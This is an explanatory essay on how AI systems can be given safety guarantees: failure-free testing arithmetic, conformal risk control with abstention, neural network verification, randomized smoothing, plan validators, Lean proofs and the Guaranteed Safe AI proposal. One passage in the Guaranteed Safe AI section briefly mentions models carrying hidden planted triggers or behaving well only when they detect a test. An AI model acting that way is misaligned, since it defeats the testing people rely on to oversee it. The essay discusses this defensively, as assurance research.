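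Simulation can also speed up the testing of busy systems. In principle, 100,000 computers, each simulating flight at 1,000 times real speed, could complete three billion flight hours in 30 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their original argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that faster, cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible. But they argued that other doubts then become more important, such as whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the "oracle" that determines which outputs are correct. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a condition that would bring the aircraft down, running the simulator for longer does not reduce that chance.

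How much simulation helps therefore depends on the system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that developers may be able to test a complete system enough if they can automate the tests or have high confidence in a realistic simulation. It treats self-driving cars as a harder case because they constantly interact with a wide variety of environments. A language model that extracts dates from contracts is easier to test automatically than one that negotiates with people, whose replies the testers would also have to simulate.

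Testers can also learn from near misses. Evaluation sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean a million daily failures. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same query, so a query that yields a harmless answer once may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of yielding a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, estimated this chance for every query in a small test. They then fitted a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale and extended it to predict the highest chance in a much larger set of queries.

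In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. This could warn a developer of a failure before it happens, but it is too imprecise to serve as a guarantee. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of the researchers' worst-query forecasts. It also assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and it is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

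### Counting what developers already know

The RAND calculation counts only a car's miles on the road as evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to include earlier evidence too. Ordinary Bayesian methods require assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. The conservative method requires a much simpler belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. It then uses the set of probabilities that fits this belief and is least favourable to the car.

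In this example, the starting odds that the car meets the human standard are 9 to 1 in the worst case. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving evidence needs to improve the odds by a factor of only about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessors start with only 10% confidence, the odds need to improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

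The result therefore depends heavily on the 90%, which the developer has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety system that stops the car without machine learning, because engineers can check such a system by conventional means. This seems harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no obvious equivalent of stopping safely once it has given bad advice.

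The conservative method can also require more evidence than RAND's classical approach once people have died. Suppose the fleet has had 43 deaths and its maker wants to show that its death rate is 20% below the human rate. With the same 90% starting confidence, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles, while the classical approach requires about 5 billion.

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to updates. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million miles it needed without a death. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles, and if they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. The new version needs more testing in the 80% case because the old version's requirement was reduced by a 90% belief about its safety, while the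 new one has only an 80% chance of being as good. For a developer who updates a model often, strong evidence that an update has done no harm could therefore save more testing than a long record for the previous version.

Old evidence also loses value when the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged car that has driven through a city's autumn and winter and is about to drive there in spring and summer. The assessors are 90% sure that it will be no less safe in the new season. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season could replace only about 120 from the new one. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

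### Pooling evidence from a large fleet

RAND's estimate of 400 years assumes only 100 cars. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called that figure "just silly" in an online discussion in December 2025. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Pooling miles across cars is attractive because every car can run the same program, so each mile is evidence about all of them.

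Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to release on a large scale, whereas Jones's fleet would already be on the road. Strigini compared this with aviation. Regulators know from past records that most large airliners have been safe, but when they certify a new type, they need to know whether it will be one of the rare exceptions that kill many passengers before anyone fixes the design.

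I find Strigini's objection persuasive for a first release, though it has less force once a small fleet is running.

A regulator could let the fleet grow in stages, each relying on the record of the stage before. Kalra and Paddock similarly suggested running pilot studies before general release and changing the rules as evidence comes in. The public would still bear part of the risk. At the death rate of human drivers, about 96 people would die over the 8.8 billion miles.

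Pooling also requires the system to stay the same. Over 14 years, a manufacturer would probably update its cars many times, and the total mileage would cover a mixture of versions. Evidence about language models accumulates much faster, since one that handles a billion queries a day reaches three billion in three days. But their failures are harder to detect than fatal crashes, because a user who receives a plausible wrong answer may never notice or report it. Without a reliable way to detect failures, a developer can't count three billion queries without a complaint as three billion successful tests.

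In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect about it and how much testing someone is willing to pay for. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though other researchers often credit them with one. Reliability requirements have also changed. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a target 100 times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

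## Statistical guarantees for models that may decline to answer

When a model can decline to answer hard cases, its developer only has to guarantee the error rate among the cases it answers. Conformal methods can do this for any model by turning its scores into a rule with a stated error rate.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a model assigns each invoice to one of six expense categories and gives every category a probability. The firm wants sets that contain the right category at least 90% of the time, and it has 100 invoices, unused in training, whose categories it knows. The standard procedure, as Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, describe it, has three steps:

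1. Score each of the 100 invoices by how badly the model did on it. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right category.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 91st as the threshold.
3. For each new invoice, output every category whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every category with a probability of at least 20%.

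The firm takes the 91st score instead of the 90th because the new invoice also counts. If it is exchangeable with the other 100, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. It has a 91/101, or 90.1%, chance of falling in the first 91 places, but only an 89.1% chance of falling in the first 90. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) gives the adjusted level as (1 − α)(1 + 1/n), where α is the allowed miss rate and n is the number of held-out cases.

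This guarantee holds no matter how bad the model is. A weak model produces larger sets, which at worst list all six categories. But the 90% is an average over both new invoices and the samples of 100 that the firm might have drawn. In about two samples out of three, the true rate will be within three percentage points of 90%, but a firm with an unlucky sample could be getting 85%.

A payment system needs one category, so the firm might let the model act only when the set contains exactly one. The 90% guarantee does not apply to those cases alone. If half of the sets contain one category, all the permitted misses could fall in that half, which would make its error rate 20%. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on two language models that choose from a list of options. With the permitted miss rate at 10%, the models got 24.5% and 12.1% of the single-answer cases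 wrong. The test data also differed from the calibration data (the held-out cases used to set the threshold), which probably explains part of the excess.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control limits the average loss. The loss can be any number between 0 and 1 that measures how wrong an output is, such as the share of fields that a model misread. A model that may decline answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold. The developer aims to choose a threshold that keeps the average loss among the answered cases below a risk target while declining as few cases as possible.

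The procedure in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tests thresholds in order from strictest to loosest. For each threshold, it computes the error rate among the calibration cases that the model would answer and adds a margin for sampling error. The threshold passes if the total is within the target. The procedure stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

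The simplest margin is √(ln(2/δ)/2n), where n is the number of answered calibration cases and δ is the accepted chance of a false guarantee. With 500 answered cases and δ at 10%, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so a 10% target allows an observed error rate of at most 4.5%. With fewer than 150 answered cases, no threshold can pass, even if the model makes no errors. When each answer is either right or wrong, the exact calculation used for failure-free tests needs only 22 answered cases, all correct.

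The fixed order matters because a developer who tried 200 thresholds and picked the one with the best results would often pick one that did well by chance. Kotte's procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test by chance, which has a probability of at most 10%. The procedure therefore guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the average error among answered cases meets the target, as long as later cases come from the same source as the calibration cases.

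### Averages, groups and single cases

An average error rate can hide a group for which the model is unreliable. Suppose 95% of the invoices that the model answers are typed and 5% are handwritten, and it gets 1% of the typed ones and 21% of the handwritten ones wrong. The average error rate is 2%, so a 2% guarantee holds, but it is of little use to a supplier who writes invoices by hand.

The firm can get a guarantee for each group by calibrating each one separately, but it has to name the groups in advance and collect enough cases from each. To certify a 0.1% error rate at 90% confidence, it needs at least 2,302 answered cases per group without an error, or about 46,000 for 20 groups. At that confidence level, each guarantee has up to a 10% chance of being false, so on average up to two of the 20 would be false.

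It is well known that no method can guarantee a useful error rate for every individual case without further assumptions. An invoice unlike any in the calibration data could belong under travel or equipment, and the calibration data would look the same either way. To guarantee 90% coverage for this invoice, a method must therefore include travel at least 90% of the time, in case travel is right, and equipment at least 90% of the time for the same reason. The same applies to the other four categories, so the set will nearly always list almost all six, and a model limited to one answer would have to decline.

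This result would not apply if the firm assumed that similar invoices have similar error rates. The firm would then have to decide what counts as similar, and it cannot use the calibration data to decide this for an invoice unlike any in that data.

### The minimum abstention rate

A model with a high error rate has to decline a minimum share of cases to meet a lower target, however good the threshold is. Kotte derives this minimum from three quantities: the model's average loss μ if it answers everything, the risk target α, and the largest loss M that a single case can produce. Let p be the share of cases that the model answers.

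The answered cases contribute at most αp to the average loss, since their own average has to meet the target. The declined cases would have contributed at most M(1 − p). Together they make up the whole of μ:

μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p)

Rearranging gives the minimum share of cases that the model must decline:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α)

Suppose the invoice reader gets 10% of invoices wrong and the firm wants 2%. Each reading is either right or wrong, so M is 1, and the model must decline at least 0.08/0.98, or 8.2%, of invoices. Out of 1,000 invoices, it misreads 100. If it declines 82 of those 100, it answers 918 invoices with 18 errors, an error rate of 1.96%. If it declines only 81 of them, the rate is 2.07%.

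That calculation assumes perfect ranking, in which the model declines only invoices it would have got wrong. With real confidence scores, some invoices the model would have got right also go to a person. The same formula gives the abstention rate in this case if M is replaced by the share of declined invoices that the model would have got wrong.

| Share of declined invoices that would have been wrong | Abstention needed to cut errors from 10% to 2% |
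|---|---|
| 100% (perfect ranking) | 8.2% |
| 50% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 44.4% |
| 10% (score carries no information) | 100% |

Kotte treats the minimum as a feasibility check to run before any calibration. The check is more useful for ruling out targets than for showing that they are achievable. When M is 1, the minimum cannot exceed the base error rate, so for a model with a 10% error rate it stays below 10% even if the target is almost zero. In practice, the abstention rate depends much more on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

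### How often the method succeeds

Kotte tested six openly available language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The models found names in text, answered questions, took multiple-choice tests and extracted fields from documents into JSON, a structured data format. Kotte combined models, datasets, confidence scores and targets between 5% and 20% into 716 configurations. The most powerful of three statistical tests certified 80 of them. These were 72 of the 88 configurations for JSON extraction, where the models' average loss was about 3%, and 8 of the 628 for the other tasks, where average losses ranged from 33% to 80%. Kotte acknowledges that the JSON results may partly reflect the regular templates in that dataset.

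When Kotte repeated the experiment with five different splits of the data, only one of 409 certified configurations exceeded its target on new data from the same datasets, although the procedure allows a 10% chance of this.

The method failed in several cases even though the minimum abstention rate was low. The largest model got 17% of multiple-choice humanities questions wrong, so it had to decline at least 7.8% of them to meet a 10% error target. No combination of confidence score and test certified that target. The confidence scores partly explain these failures. The best general-purpose score was the share of ten repeated answers that matched the model's main answer. On the seven datasets other than JSON, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one between 60% and 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

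Kotte also tried simpler policies that tune a threshold on calibration data without a statistical margin. At a 10% target, these heuristics missed the target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings while declining about 85% to 87% of cases. The certified configurations missed it in none and declined 7.5% of cases. This comparison favors the certified method because it excludes the settings that the method could not certify, which were mostly the hard ones. The heuristics' failure rate is also close to the 10% that the formal guarantee permits, but with the guarantee, the developer knows the limit before release.

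### When the cases change

All of these guarantees assume exchangeability. Kotte tested what can happen without it by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, for example moving from news articles to social media posts or from trivia questions to Google searches. Fourteen of the 16 transfers missed a 10% target, and in the other two the model declined nearly everything.

In these transfers, the models got 40% to 84% of the new cases wrong, so even with perfect ranking they would have had to decline between a third and four-fifths of those cases. The experiment shows that a threshold set on the old task gives no protection on a much harder one, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a mild shift.

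Updating the threshold after each result did not help, and 14 of the 16 transfers still missed the target. I would not conclude much from this failure, because the rule as printed lowers the threshold after errors, which makes the model answer more. In six transfers, the updated model declined at most 5% of cases. The rule also counts declined cases as error-free, so a model that declines half of its cases and gets 20% of the rest wrong would appear to meet a 10% target.

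Kotte's monitor with full feedback keeps a running upper bound on the error rate at each threshold and lets the model answer only where that bound is within the target. It stayed within the target in all 16 transfers, but only by declining every case. On easier streams of cases, it let one model answer 65% of JSON cases at a 10% target, without an error, and 97% of cases in a name-finding task at a 40% target.

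The monitor needs the true answer to every case, including those the model declined. In unsupervised use, a person supplies the right answer for the declined cases, but nobody checks the answered ones, so the firm lacks the labels that would reveal errors. The monitor's bound also covers the average of all past cases above a threshold, so after a sudden change the model could give a run of wrong answers before the average reflected the change.

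Other researchers try to repair the calibration itself. Most of the newer methods build on reweighting, which dates from 2019. It weights each calibration case by the share of that kind of case in use divided by its share in the calibration data. In the example with typed and handwritten invoices, suppose the handwritten share of answered invoices rises from 5% to a third. Each handwritten calibration invoice then gets a weight of 6.7 and each typed one a weight of 0.7, and the estimated error rate rises from 2% to 7.7%. The firm could see that its old threshold no longer meets the target. The estimate also becomes less precise, because 1,000 calibration invoices with these weights carry about as much information as 372 unweighted ones.

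Reweighting assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, a condition called covariate shift. The model must be as accurate on handwritten invoices as before, and the developer must know the weights or estimate them well. Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate the weights for language models directly from text because prompts vary in too many ways.

Lin and colleagues instead convert each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones and use its output to weight the old ones. This domain-aware calibration needs a batch of prompts from the new setting, but not their correct answers. It assumes that prompts with similar meanings lead to similar scores.

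The method was tested on 16 language models by calibrating on one school or professional subject and testing on another, using all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With a 90% coverage target, standard conformal prediction fell short on more than half of the pairs for several models. The new method raised every model's median coverage, with modestly larger prediction sets, but still fell short on some pairs. The theory allows for this because it guarantees coverage of 90% minus a gap that depends on how much the scores have changed. That gap cannot be measured without correct answers from the new setting.

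Opoku and Banahene studied whether such weights help when a system also updates its threshold after every case. The system predicts an upper limit on each case's risk and adjusts the level after seeing whether the true risk exceeded that limit. They proved that this keeps the long-run share of exceedances close to the target whatever the weights. In their tests, similarity weights brought no consistent gain over simply using recent cases. The proof assumes nothing about the shift, but it requires the true outcome after every decision. It also allows long stretches with too many errors, because it covers only the long-run average.

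Another response is to certify only when the evidence is good enough. A certificate that covers only the error rate can be uninformative, because a model can keep its error rate low by declining nearly every case. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) let the operator set two limits: a maximum error rate and a minimum share of cases that the model must answer. Their procedure either certifies that the model meets both limits or issues no certificate. It uses labelled cases from the old setting and unlabelled cases from the new one, and it assumes covariate shift in which no kind of case becomes more common by more than a known factor.

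Liu and colleagues tested the procedure in 1,024 artificial settings. It certified 583 when given the exact weights but only eight when it had to estimate them, and it issued no false certificates in either case. The version that estimates the weights also assumes that the developer has already divided the cases into groups and that the shift changes only how common each group is. When the researchers moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the procedure did not issue a certificate. An operator can respond by collecting labelled cases from the new setting, but if the procedure fails to issue certificates this often, it will rarely support unsupervised use.

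Saeed and colleagues certify a separate threshold for each setting from which they have labelled data, and use a cautious one elsewhere. They state that "No such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts". Their method missed its 10% target in 4 of 27 tests on shifted data with the smaller of two models and in 6 of 27 with the larger. A single threshold, certified on pooled data from six tasks, did about as well. With it, the smaller model missed the target in 5 tests and answered 38% of the cases, and the larger missed it in 3 and answered 56%.

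The researchers also removed the right option from some lists, leaving only wrong answers. With the pooled threshold, the smaller model still answered 64% of these questions and the larger one 83%. A developer who relies on abstention for safety should test such questions in particular, because a model that ranks familiar cases well may still answer when every option is wrong.

### Who takes the declined cases

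Someone has to handle every case that the model declines, so the abstention rate measures how much human work remains. If the firm receives 10,000 invoices a month, an abstention rate of 8.2% leaves about 820 for its clerks, and one of 44.4% leaves about 4,440. A model with a certified 2% error rate could have either abstention rate, so a buyer needs to see both the error rate and the abstention rate.

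The abstention rate can understate the work left for people because declined cases tend to be harder. Suppose a clerk needs two minutes for an ordinary invoice and six for one the model declines. Before the firm bought the model, its clerks spent about 388 hours a month on invoices. With 8.2% abstention, they still spend 82 hours, or 21% of the original time.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the clerks' own mistakes. If they get 5% of the declined invoices wrong, the overall error rate is about 2.2%, slightly above the firm's 2% target. In some uses, a person may not be able to take over in time. A driverless car that declines to decide at a junction, for example, needs an automatic fallback.

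Kotte suggests setting the risk target by dividing the cost of declining a case by the cost of an error, which matches the earlier rule for dropping checks. Strictly, the ratio applies to the chance of error in each case rather than to the average error rate. If declining costs $2 and an error costs $500, answering an invoice with a 1% chance of error has an expected cost of $5, so the model should decline it even if the average error rate among answered invoices is only 0.1%.

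Staffing also has to allow for shifts in the data. A firm with enough clerks to handle 8% of its invoices will have a backlog if a new group of suppliers raises the abstention rate to 44%. Kotte's monitor would have sent every case in the 16 transfers back to a person.

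## Mathematical proof of a model or of its outputs

A mathematical proof can hold for every input in a stated range, so unlike a statistical bound, it remains true when the mix of cases changes, as long as the new cases stay within that range. Engineers can try to prove properties of a neural network, of a single answer or program it has produced, or of a whole system's behavior in a mathematical model of its surroundings.

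### Proving a property of a network

The usual example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks used to choose how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Researchers wrote ten properties the networks should have. One is that "clear of conflict" must never get the lowest score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

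A solver can prove that a property holds for every input in a range, which testing cannot do because the inputs vary continuously. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of which neurons output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula that ordinary algebra can handle. There are 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but the solver can rule out large groups of them at once as it searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If it eliminates every combination, the property holds for all inputs in the range. The first attempts on ACAS Xu took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

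Bound propagation is usually faster. It works out, layer by layer, how large or small each neuron's output can be. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, one neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the network adds the two. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding these ranges shows only that the sum is at most 2. Bounding each output with a straight line gives a tighter result. The first neuron's output is at most (1 + x)/2 and the second's is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when these bounds are added, which proves that the sum is at most 1. If the bounds are still too loose, the program splits the problem into smaller ranges and bounds each one separately, a method called branch-and-bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual contest for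 such software, in which the best tools combined linear bounds with branch-and-bound. They had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property.

A successful proof means that the failure being checked never happens for any input within the specified range. It does not cover failures for which nobody wrote a property, and many important properties, such as recognising every pedestrian, are hard to write formally. For image networks, researchers usually prove local robustness, which means that no small change to a given image changes the label the network gives it.

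In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network labels 83.5% of test images correctly. A verifier proved that 66.0% of the images were labelled correctly and would keep the same label if every colour value shifted by up to 2 steps out of 255. It ran out of time on another 6.6%. The 66.0% was measured on test images, so it may not hold for a different mix of images. An operator could run the verifier on each new image, but it could prove only that the label is stable under such shifts, not that it is right.

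### How far this is from a language model

The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in 2025, has 671 billion, almost 5,000 times as many. Even this comparison understates the gap, because the large network is an older type of image classifier and some of its 18 test properties allowed only a single pixel to change. Language models are transformers, and the competition's benchmark of vision transformers used networks with at most 76,000 parameters. Its designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify.

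Transformers are hard to verify because of their attention heads as well as their size. An attention head is a component that sets how much each word draws on the others. Ataei (2026) proved in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that finding the worst case for one head is NP-hard when all the words' numerical representations can vary within ranges, so no known method solves every such problem efficiently. The exact worst case is much easier to compute if the possible word substitutions are listed in advance. Ataei also tested a new method on every head of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Its bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of standard linear bound propagation. When a proof fails with bounds as loose as the standard ones, an engineer can't tell whether the model is fragile or the method is poor.

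The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. Bound propagation avoids this by using the network's internal equations, but it has the problems that Ataei describes.

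Developers can instead verify a small network that guards a large one. One competition benchmark uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then proves that the classifier gives the right label to every point in a box around several rewordings of the sentence. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

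Verifiers are software, so they can have bugs. In the competition's main track, the winning tool solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems and gave one result that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The fourth-placed tool solved 2,637 and gave 94 such results. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. They also note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a network can behave differently from its equations when an output is very close to a limit.

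### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for much larger networks because it needs only their outputs. To classify an image, a program makes many copies, adds random noise to each one, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common label. Suppose the network would give that label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Nobody can then change the majority label without altering the image by at least:

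R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values.

The formula works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. If the change has size d, the winning label's share can fall from p to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This lower bound stays above one half until d reaches R.

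The program has to estimate p from a sample, using the same arithmetic as failure-free testing. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. Then p is at least 99.3% at 99.9% confidence, and R is 1.23. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this is equivalent to shifting every colour value by almost 6 steps out of 255. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, R rises only to 1.91.

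The result is a proof with a confidence level, since up to 0.1% of such certificates could be false. It covers the majority vote rather than the original network, and each decision requires running the network at least hundreds of times. Noise also tends to make the network less accurate. The method suits images better than text, because deleting the word "not" from a sentence is a tiny edit that reverses its meaning.

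### Checking answers instead of models

A program can often check an answer with far less work than it takes to find one. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. To check a plan of 1,000 moves, a program simulates each move, confirms that it is legal and compares the final arrangement with the goal. If ten moves are possible at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of that length, and a planner has to find one that works. The check also requires no information about the model that wrote the plan.

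Carchidi's example of a performance guarantee comes from this puzzle. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested Fast Downward, a classical planner, and OpenAI's o1-preview on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Fast Downward solved all 600, in about a quarter of a second each. OpenAI's model solved 587, taking 40 seconds each and costing about $42 per 100 problems. It solved only 24% of 110 larger problems, which had up to 20 blocks. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it correctly called 27 unsolvable but produced full plans for 54. Such plans would be dangerous if a machine carried them out unsupervised.

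Newer language models, unlike earlier ones, have outperformed classical planners on some harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with three classical planners on 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the three planners. One of them was LAMA, which *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) runs as a configuration of Fast Downward. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports a much larger gap, but on problems chosen to be hard for classical planners and with a time limit of five minutes instead of 30.

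| Test | Classical planner | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Valmeekam and colleagues: 600 small Blocksworld problems | Fast Downward: 600 | o1-preview: 587 |
| The same problems with the names disguised | Fast Downward: 600 | o1-preview: 317 |
| Corrêa and colleagues: 45 Blocksworld problems, many of them large | LAMA: 28 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 34 |
| Corrêa and colleagues: 360 tasks in eight domains | Scorpion Maidu: 234 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 245 |
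| *SafeGen-LLM*: 48 hard Blocksworld problems | Fast Downward: 13 | GPT-5.2: 48 |

Fast Downward's perfect score therefore applies only to small problems. It guarantees that any plan it produces will be valid under the rules it received. When a problem is too hard, it runs out of time and returns no plan, so an operator knows to use a fallback. A language model, however, may return an invalid plan that looks just like a valid one.

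A checker removes this difference. Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan from the language models with a validation program called VAL and discarded the invalid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and VAL together produced 245 valid plans and left 115 tasks unsolved. Discarding invalid plans resembles abstention, but it doesn't rely on a threshold that depends on new cases resembling old ones. If the tasks become harder, the combined system solves fewer of them, but the plans that pass are still valid. Valmeekam and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which a language model keeps proposing plans until one passes. In earlier tests, this arrangement solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems.

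Lean is a comparable checker for mathematics, a programming language in which a small program verifies each step of a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). A mathematician checking those results has to follow the whole argument, whereas if Lean has verified a proof, the mathematician only has to check that the formal theorem and its definitions match the manuscript's.

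That remaining check matters because a proved statement can be misread. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. Someone could therefore prove that a − b is never negative, and a careless reader might take this as a fact about ordinary subtraction.

The same approach works for software when someone can state exactly what a program should do. If a language model translates a program from one programming language to another, the original can serve as the specification, and a verifier can try to prove that the two always behave the same way. Most office work has no such specification. A program can check that the lines of an invoice add up to the total, which would catch a misplaced decimal point in one line, but the check would miss an error such as reading the wrong supplier's name.

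### Proving that a whole system is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes extending this kind of checking to actions in the physical world. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what effects each output would have and how uncertain that prediction is. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

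One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease, and the specification would forbid sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen. An AI system could propose any sequence, but the machine would make it only if the verifier showed that the risk was below a set limit.

The best argument for this design is that it does not require anyone to understand the AI system. A verifier that checks each proposed action can work with a network of any size, which avoids the limits of bound propagation. It also protects against failures that testing is likely to miss, such as a planted trigger that is cryptographically hard to find, or a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. A sound verifier would block the resulting harmful actions, as long as every action had to pass it. Developers could also reuse much of the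 work by checking new AI systems against an existing world model and specification.

A proof covers only the written specification and the modelled world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge several forms of this problem. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had left out. Even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. A specification that forbids a chatbot from giving harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a model of what users do with the advice. If developers use a simpler measure instead, a capable system may find actions that satisfy the measure and still do harm.

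They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by a known amount. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a warehouse robot acts once a second and the model is wrong at most once in a million steps. Over a day, or 86,400 steps, the guarantee is about 92%. For a 99.9% guarantee, the model could be wrong no more than about once in 86 million steps. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 260 million steps without an error, which would take one robot more than eight years. The proof therefore doesn't remove the need for statistical evidence, although many robots could share the testing and many AI systems could use the same model.

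Another reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption and a monitor can watch for signs that it no longer holds. But this reply does not show that anyone can write a world model good enough for a home or a hospital.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, its existence would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker because the system's knowledge might be spread across billions of parameters in a form that no person could audit, and the proposal depends on people being able to trust the model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict, especially in models of human behaviour. They suggest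 proving safety for a whole set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. If the set is too broad, though, the system may become useless. For example, a car that had to be safe even if any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment could hardly drive through a town.

Progress by 2026 has been clearest in the verifier. The proposal predicted that AI systems could take over much of the expert labour that formal verification requires, and OpenAI's Lean proofs and Vibecheck are evidence for this. Two researchers built Vibecheck, a verification tool, in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second out of 13 tools in the 2026 competition, with no incorrect results recorded in the main track. Neither achievement supplies a model of the human body or a definition of harm. The nearer-term uses that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, such as machines that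 nobody can log in to without the right credentials, need much simpler models and definitions.

### Whether guarantees require symbolic methods

A proof needs a formal statement of what counts as correct and a program that applies formal rules to it, so some symbolic component is unavoidable, but it can sit outside the model. Checking Gemini's plans with VAL gives the same guarantee of validity that Fast Downward gives for its own plans, without any change to Gemini's architecture or training. Carchidi, who calls his own view highly biased, thinks that guarantees seem to need symbolic methods built into the models themselves, but the evidence supports only this weaker claim.

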